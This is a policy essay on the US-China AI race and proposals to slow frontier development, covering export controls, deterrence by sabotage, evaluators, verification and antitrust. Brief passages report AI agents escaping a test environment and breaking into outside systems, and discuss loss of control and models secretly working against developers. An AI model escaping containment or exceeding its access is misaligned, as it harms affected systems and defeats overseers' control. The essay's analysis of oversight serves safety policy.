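
The Trump administration has mostly left AGI development to private companies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, contains more than 90 measures, such as removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and selling American AI systems to allies. The race it describes is as much about markets and technical standards as about AGI. Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, is meant to apply AI to scientific research rather than to build AGI.

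Trump's own statements in autumn 2026 were more sweeping. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He conceded that it had "some bad elements" and needed watching, and in September he had signed a voluntary safety accord with leading companies. (He prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, so in American government statements the phrase covers ordinary chatbots too.)

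### What has to be true for winning to help

The case for trying to win the race as a nation has three premises: superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, whoever builds it first gets that advantage, and the winner can control what it has built.

The history of nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, yet it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence could give a country powers the bomb didn't, including the ability to disarm a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect armies, like other organisations, to need years to adopt whatever AI invented.

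Whether being first matters depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. If a country is seven months ahead and its AI makes research ten times as fast, it can make nearly six years of ordinary progress before its rival reaches the same starting point. If AI only doubles the speed, the country makes 14 months of progress, which is far less likely to decide a war. A rival could also erase most of the lead overnight by stealing the leader's model, as Chinese spies do to OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

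The third premise is in tension with the second. The faster AI improves itself, the more a short lead matters, but the less time the leader has to check each model before it builds the next. Someone who expects a seven-month lead to be decisive therefore has to explain how the leader will keep control of its models during those months. In July 2026, when progress was much slower than this argument assumes, OpenAI couldn't keep its agents inside a test environment.

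### What China is trying to do

The Chinese government has shown some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, said the country should attach importance to it while guarding against the risks. But its main AI policy is about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council published the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to put AI into industry, science, consumer products, public services and government. The plan sets no date for AGI, but it targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

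If a government thought superintelligence was a few years away and would decide everything, it would probably have different priorities. China's plan could be cover for a secret project, but a large one would need a great many chips and many of the country's best researchers. The AI Futures Project has seen no sign that China is merging its AI companies.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government appears to be. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary aim in February 2025 and described it that September as a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud computing over three years and later said it would spend more. The original commitment averages about $18 billion a year, roughly a tenth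 of the average amount that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are each spending in 2026. So Chinese laboratories are racing American ones, but it is much less clear that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence.

Abroad, China presents itself as a supporter of shared rules. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal is weak evidence of restraint, because China would gain influence by hosting the organisation and could support shared rules while still trying to build the best models.

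Chinese state media were suspicious of the American calls for a slowdown. Alberto reported that the Global Times saw Amodei's September proposal as a way to keep China behind. Chinese developers are more immediately worried that Washington will restrict or ban their open-weight models, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

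### How far behind are Chinese models?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The AI Futures Project also put the gap at about seven months in August. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a gap of four to eight months between open-weight and closed models. This is an imperfect measure of the gap between the two countries, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese but some Chinese models are closed. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

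These numbers are fairly similar, considering how different the methods are. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, while Amodei was judging a single model. The gap also changes suddenly whenever either side releases a model. If a Chinese model released in August matches an American one from January, the lag that day is seven months. The day before, China's best model may have matched only an American one from the previous summer, a lag of more than a year.

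All of the estimates could be too low. They rely on models that people outside the companies can use, and American companies sometimes withhold a better one, as Anthropic did with Mythos for four months. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, which may help them more on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work. But a Chinese company could be withholding a model too.

A lag in test scores is also a poor guide to how many copies of a model a country can run, and that number could matter more once AI does much of the research. Two countries with equally good models would then progress at very different speeds if one had ten times as many chips.

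### Chips and borrowed time

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls are usually meant to keep the United States ahead, but they could also make it safer to slow down. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so that American companies can take more time without losing their lead.

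For a rough idea of how this works, suppose that American companies are seven months ahead, measured at the normal speed of progress, and that they slow down while China carries on. The lead then lasts this long:

| American pace | China at full speed | Controls slow China by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 9 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 28 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 28 months | Indefinitely |

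Controls help little with a complete stop but a lot with a moderate slowdown, which fits Amodei's preference for pacing over a pause. The calculation probably overstates the risk of American restraint, because it assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies learn from American models, they would also slow down when American companies do.

The controls have certainly been a burden. Liang said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China can buy with a licence, but Bessent reported few orders for it as China tried to build its own supply. Beijing may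 prefer to put up with worse chips for now rather than depend on American ones. If so, the controls may be speeding up the development of a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make the controls useless.

American export controls also have large gaps. Chinese companies have been renting chips in other countries, and Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has alleged on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China.

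Under a Commerce Department rule of 16 November, exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies remote access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

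The threshold is low enough to hinder large training runs. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so repeating that run on 750 similar chips would take five months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 14 years at the same rate. But the limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might be able to rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places and use them for experiments or for running finished models. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, so somebody has to check that chips rented under the exemption are used for that purpose.

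Some in Congress want to go further. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a bill on remote access that has passed the House, and Senate proposals, including one to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China. Three House committee chairmen want four such measures in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. It would be harder for a president to trade away a law than a rule in talks with Beijing.

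It is hard to say whether the controls have lengthened the American lead. After four years of controls, the gap is still about seven months. It might have been shorter without them, or Chinese companies might have compensated by using chips more efficiently. The harm to diplomacy is easier to see. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could also withhold minerals such as gallium and germanium, because its suspension of a ban on selling them to the United States was due to expire in late November.

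Amodei is therefore asking China to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to keep it behind. China might still agree, since it would also suffer from an AI that nobody could control. But a slowdown on those terms would preserve the American lead, and Chinese officials could easily see that.

### A race that people talk into existence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks the race between states is largely a story Americans tell. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. The story is useful to American companies because they can claim to be defending the free world as a reason to avoid regulation.

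He also worries that the story could come true. American leaders announce a race for dominance and cut off China's chip supply. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to use AI against them, so they spend more on their own programme and make it more secretive. Americans then cite that programme as proof that they were right to race.

The main objection is that a rival can be dangerous even if its government does not intend to race. DeepSeek and Alibaba want AGI whatever the State Council's priorities are, and if either succeeded, the government could take control of the result. Americans who fear that outcome have reason to care about the seven-month gap. China also wanted independence from foreign chips long before the 2022 export controls, so it is hard to know how much of its effort is a reaction to them.

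Even so, if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, the United States has more room to slow down than Trump suggests, and it should be careful not to give China a reason to start racing.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept for the sake of argument the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and put survival first. They argue that these assumptions imply a race would be extremely dangerous for the country that starts it.

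If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds, by war if necessary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. An AI that can defeat a great power could also threaten its makers if they lose control of it, and racing leaves them less time to prevent that. Even if they keep control, whoever commands the system could overpower the courts, the legislature and every other domestic check, and a democracy that won the race might cease to be one.

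To see how these dangers combine, suppose that the United States has a 70% chance of being first and then, if each earlier step goes well, an 80% chance of avoiding a preventive attack, a 70% chance of keeping control of the AI and an 80% chance of remaining a democracy. The chance of the victory the racers want is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 31%. A more optimistic reader could easily get above 50%, but would still have to compare that with what an agreement might achieve.

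Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. This is essentially the stag hunt. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could likewise lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. (Their co-authors include Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a prohibition, and Leonard Dung, who co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so this isn't fully independent support.)

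The trap applies only to people who share its assumptions. A leader who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage has less reason to fear a preventive war, and can keep racing for the ordinary benefits. Trump's description of AI as almost completely good suggests that he is closer to this view. Aschenbrenner would reply that a big enough lead leaves time for safety, but he had a two-year lead in mind, and the actual lead is about seven months. In practice, trust also requires a way to check what the other side is doing, and a country that could build superintelligence in secret would still be tempted to.

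### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country is in danger when a rival gets close to superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. They therefore expect states to disable rivals' threatening projects before those projects succeed. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

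An attacker could begin by spying on a project and then secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide, so each side can threaten the other's. If both governments know this, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance, because the other would sabotage its project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they expect would typically lead to "extreme escalation".

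Unlike a treaty, deterrence doesn't require trust, and MIRI's draft treaty also relies on sabotage and air strikes as a last resort. But the red line for deterrence is vague. Two governments could look at the same data centre and disagree about whether it was about to produce superintelligence, whereas anyone can see that a missile has landed. A government that waited for certainty might attack too late, and one that acted on suspicion might start a war over an ordinary model. If the red line were a limit on the size of training runs, like the one in MIRI's treaty, each side would at least know what the other would attack.

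*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, partly because it would slow both countries rather than speed them up. Deterrence could hinder the most advanced systems for a while, but it probably couldn't stop progress for good. It would also become much more dangerous if companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, because the only threat left would be a missile strike.

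Deterrence through the threat of sabotage conflicts with good security, because defences against thieves and spies would also make quiet sabotage harder. Anthropic delayed its training in 2026 partly to keep thieves out, and Aschenbrenner wants laboratories that Chinese spies can't enter. A government that relied on deterrence would have to accept some vulnerability at home, which would be difficult to explain to companies that have spent billions of dollars on data centres.

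Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. VOA reports that on 22 November he published an essay warning about loss of control, in which he said it was "hard to imagine" people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He called for AI researchers to leave the "default path". Two months earlier, Meta's chief executive had rejected a joint slowdown.

### The hotline and what followed

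After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But while the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical.

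A channel is useful only if both sides know when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This is possible, since OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face and, according to Australia, one breached a government health data portal. If the next victim were a Chinese ministry, a quick call could help persuade Beijing that the breach was an accident and not an American attack.

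Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on what counts as serious. Each would also need technical staff to handle the reports. The governments could disagree about how much to disclose, because a full explanation of how an agent escaped might reveal how capable the model was. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suspected that the September agreement was already close to the limit of what the two countries would accept. He said China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

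On 10 November Bessent widened the dialogue's purpose somewhat, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These exchanges would help with safety even if neither country slowed down. They could also be a first step towards verifying a slowdown, since inspectors from both sides would need to agree on what to measure.

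Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without a person involved.

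The reported agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI would be broader than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but not military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that it is also unclear whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, and that neither government has explained how it would check on the other.

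Military commanders will be under pressure to break such a promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies. Requiring a person to approve each decision slows an army down, much as precautions slow a team in the 2013 model. Goodwill between the two sides would also be at its lowest in a war.

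Trump says Xi will attend the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist who follows China, told NDTV that Xi's team should "negotiate night and day" before then to stop further chip controls, so negotiators will have to divide their time between chips and AI safety.

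## The Pacing the Frontier letter and what a joint slowdown would need

In July 2026, two months before Amodei called for slower progress, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and says these tools don't exist yet. It seeks to give companies and governments the option to slow down but, unlike the 2023 pause letter, doesn't ask any company to do so.

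The number of signatories has since reached 1,386. Besides Amodei, they include Pachocki of OpenAI, Kaplan of Anthropic, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. But the letter is a statement by employees, not companies, and Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown in September despite Zhao's signature.

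The signatories' reasons vary a lot, and they can all support building a way to slow down while disagreeing about when to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to survive. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wants to capture the benefits of an intelligence explosion while pacing only the riskiest capabilities. Sutskever thinks the plan can work only internationally and warns that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing the tools for a slowdown before the government gets involved.

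### Deciding when to slow down

Companies that agree to slow down together need a shared measure of when to do it. Computing power is relatively easy to count, but measuring it would have missed much of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A limit on perplexity would account for more efficient pretraining but not for the gains from later training.

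Capability tests tie the slowdown to a particular danger. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a checkpoint for models that can exploit software flaws on their own. If a model did so at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it met set alignment standards before developing it further or deploying it. The tests would have to keep up with the models, but the full title of a METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tests would also have to cover unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

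The speed of AI-led research is closest to what worries Amodei, but it is the hardest of these to measure. In its autumn review of Anthropic, METR found that the company's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If an agreement had required companies to slow down once progress reached twice its former speed, METR couldn't have said whether Anthropic had reached that speed, even with access to internal data.

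Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other weaknesses in the index. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff estimates are no substitute for the index. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

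Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about a threshold of this kind. In a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR accepted that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later went further. She read METR's report and Anthropic's policy as implying that AI had already passed the policy's line for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

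One remedy is to require a company to slow down unless reviewers can rule out that it has crossed the threshold. With METR's confidence interval, that rule would have required Anthropic to slow down at any threshold below 2.8. It would also give companies a reason to help reviewers measure more precisely, whereas uncertainty now lets them carry on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Rivals also need to know that everyone is keeping to the agreement, which they can't learn from ordinary pre-release tests. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with remote access for 10 business days, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An embedded evaluator can also read internal documents, talk to staff and see how the company trains a model, so it is much more likely to notice a training run that the company didn't mention.

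Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while embedded evaluators can only publish what they find. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

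Those six people come from METR. Since October they have had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove certain kinds of information, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and Mowshowitz examines those agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

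| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
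| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come fairly close to the employee-like access that Amodei promised, but OpenAI hasn't. OpenAI's evaluators can't read its internal Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which in Amodei's plan is a main purpose of embedding evaluators. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen them.

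METR now works with both companies, so in principle it could assure each that the other was keeping to a deal, without revealing secrets. It couldn't yet confirm that OpenAI was complying, because a company can slow one training run while speeding up another.

Secrecy will remain a problem even with better access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The worry is reasonable, and evaluators can leak too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. But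 when a company redacts the evidence, its rivals have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

So the evaluator's independence matters a great deal. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly, and the two already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Its critics reply that one of its funders, Open Philanthropy, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president (The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). METR has said that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold, which is evidence against bias. Still, OpenAI or Google might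 not want a training run to depend on METR's word alone.

### How good must detection be?

Suppose a company gains *g* if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses *l* if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl* on average. Complying is worth zero, so it pays when

*p* > *g*/(*g* + *l*)

With *g* = 3 and *l* = 9, inspectors need to catch more than 25% of cheats, assuming that a company loses nothing by complying. But a company that thinks its rival is cheating expects to fall behind if it complies. If that loss is *d*, the required chance of detection becomes (*g* + *d*)/(*g* + *l*), which is 50% when *d* is also 3.

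The gain from cheating may also grow very large near superintelligence. Today a company that broke a limit might win a few months of extra sales. Once AI does most of the research, the same few months could give a company a lead that keeps growing, or give a state a decisive military advantage. If *g* rises from 3 to 81 and *l* stays at 9, inspectors have to catch 90% of cheats even when the rival is honest. Heavier penalties help only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it has, and a state with superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to punish.

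Faster research also gives inspectors less time to find a secret project. Suppose they have a 10% chance of noticing one each month. They would catch 72% of projects that last a year, but only 27% of three-month projects and 19% of two-month projects. With the original numbers, a two-month project is worth the risk, but a three-month project narrowly isn't. An agreement that works in 2027 could therefore fail later even if the inspections and penalties stay the same.

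### Checking other countries

Governments are unlikely to let a rival's evaluators work inside their laboratories, so proposals for agreements between states usually start with chips. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, combines a register of large clusters with inspections. The tools are at very different stages of development.

A chip register could start soonest because it needs record-keeping more than new technology, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. It would be least effective for chips that owners had already bought or smuggled. Inspectors can visit a declared data centre and count the chips, but they can't tell from a count whether the owner is using them to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. To find out, they need to see records of the work or attach monitoring equipment that both sides trust, without copying the owner's secrets.

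On-chip reporting, in which the hardware sends out its location or a record of its work, is the furthest from ready for a treaty. The owner has physical access to the chip and might tamper with it, and older chips without the feature will stay in use for years. Amodei supports a Chip Security bill in Congress, according to Mowshowitz. Its 2025 version would have required a way to verify where exported chips were. That would help against smuggling, but an owner could use a chip to violate an agreement without moving it.

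METR's findings about Anthropic also support the view of MIRI's team that inspectors would have to watch research as well as chips.

### Permission to agree

American companies might also break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts often weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm to competition, but they treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output and treat it the same way, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal.

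The firm cites a 1978 Supreme Court case as a close and unfavorable precedent for a joint slowdown. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court ruled against the society, holding that safety did not justify suppressing competition.

The legal risk depends on the form of the agreement, though. Holland & Knight thinks companies would be safer if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable. Existing law gives some research collaborations partial protection. Embedded evaluators don't require an agreement between rivals.

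Amodei suggested in a footnote that the government could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions to allow a joint limit on pace. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed versions of his proposals within hours. A narrow waiver could let companies discuss safety thresholds with officials present, but not prices or customers. A law requiring every frontier company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree with each other.

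Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks the companies are making excuses. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, arguing that their two companies are the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. He is right that either company could slow down alone. But he also told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", and they could be sued for making such an agreement.

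### Who would enforce it?

Hassabis wants an AI version of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, the laboratories would fund a body to check frontier models before release, and it could coordinate a slowdown if the models became too dangerous. Industry funding would let the body hire people who understand the models, but would also make it dependent on the companies it polices. FINRA works under government supervision, and it has power because the law requires most brokers to join and it can fine or expel them. A body that companies could leave at will would be much weaker.

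The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. Each company promised four layers of oversight, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes:

1. Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into other systems.
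2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

None of these layers limits the pace of development. The Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can pick a different evaluator and pass a different test. The promise to meet regularly and set common standards may be the most useful part for a slowdown. The signatories said it might make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

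Binding laws already cover some of the same issues. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These laws give competitors some common rules, but none limits how fast they can develop AI.

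The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two representatives introduced in Congress in July, would create something closer to an enforcer. The Commerce Department would license private organisations to judge whether the biggest developers' safety plans were good enough, including for models used only internally. The government could also impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe seemed imminent. These details come from the amuseonx newsletter's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, which warns that too few organisations might qualify and that developers might wait months for an appointment. Such a shortage would slow careful companies as much as careless ones.

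Britain wants an international agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
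- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham's warning drew on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute could do some of the checking, since it has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but it needs companies to cooperate. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute.

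The four principles don't include a limit on pace either. Leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham himself said the world couldn't wait that long to act. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and Trump has dismissed international guardrails.

### Cartels, concentrated power and outsiders

Sacks and other critics fear that a pacing agreement would give AI companies a good excuse to form a cartel. An ordinary cartel makes money by selling less at higher prices. Anthropic and OpenAI could profit in a similar way by releasing new models less often, spending less on training and keeping their lead. The American Conservative adds that the rules would burden newcomers most.

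How far this is true depends on the rules. An agreement could limit the training of more capable models while leaving companies free to compete on price and to sell the models they already have. Thresholds can also protect newcomers. The FRONTIER Act's strictest requirements would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But these requirements, like the law Amodei proposes, would still burden a challenger that was catching up.

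An authority that can slow every company has a lot of power itself. It could approve a favoured company's model and hold up a rival's, and a small group of evaluators would know more about the frontier than most governments do. Splitting the job would help. One body could set the threshold, another could check whether a company had crossed it, and a court could hear appeals. But each extra step takes time, which may be scarce in an emergency.

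Developers outside the agreement are harder to deal with. A federal law could bind Meta even if Zuckerberg never volunteered, but it couldn't bind DeepSeek. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If it doesn't, American companies can slow down only until their lead runs out. A long enough pause would also let open-weight models catch up, and nobody can recall those models once people have downloaded them.

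The members could reserve the right to speed up again if an outsider came close. That would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would have the same weakness as OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals' safeguards. A narrower version would let members match but not exceed an outsider's capabilities, and only if they kept their safeguards in place.
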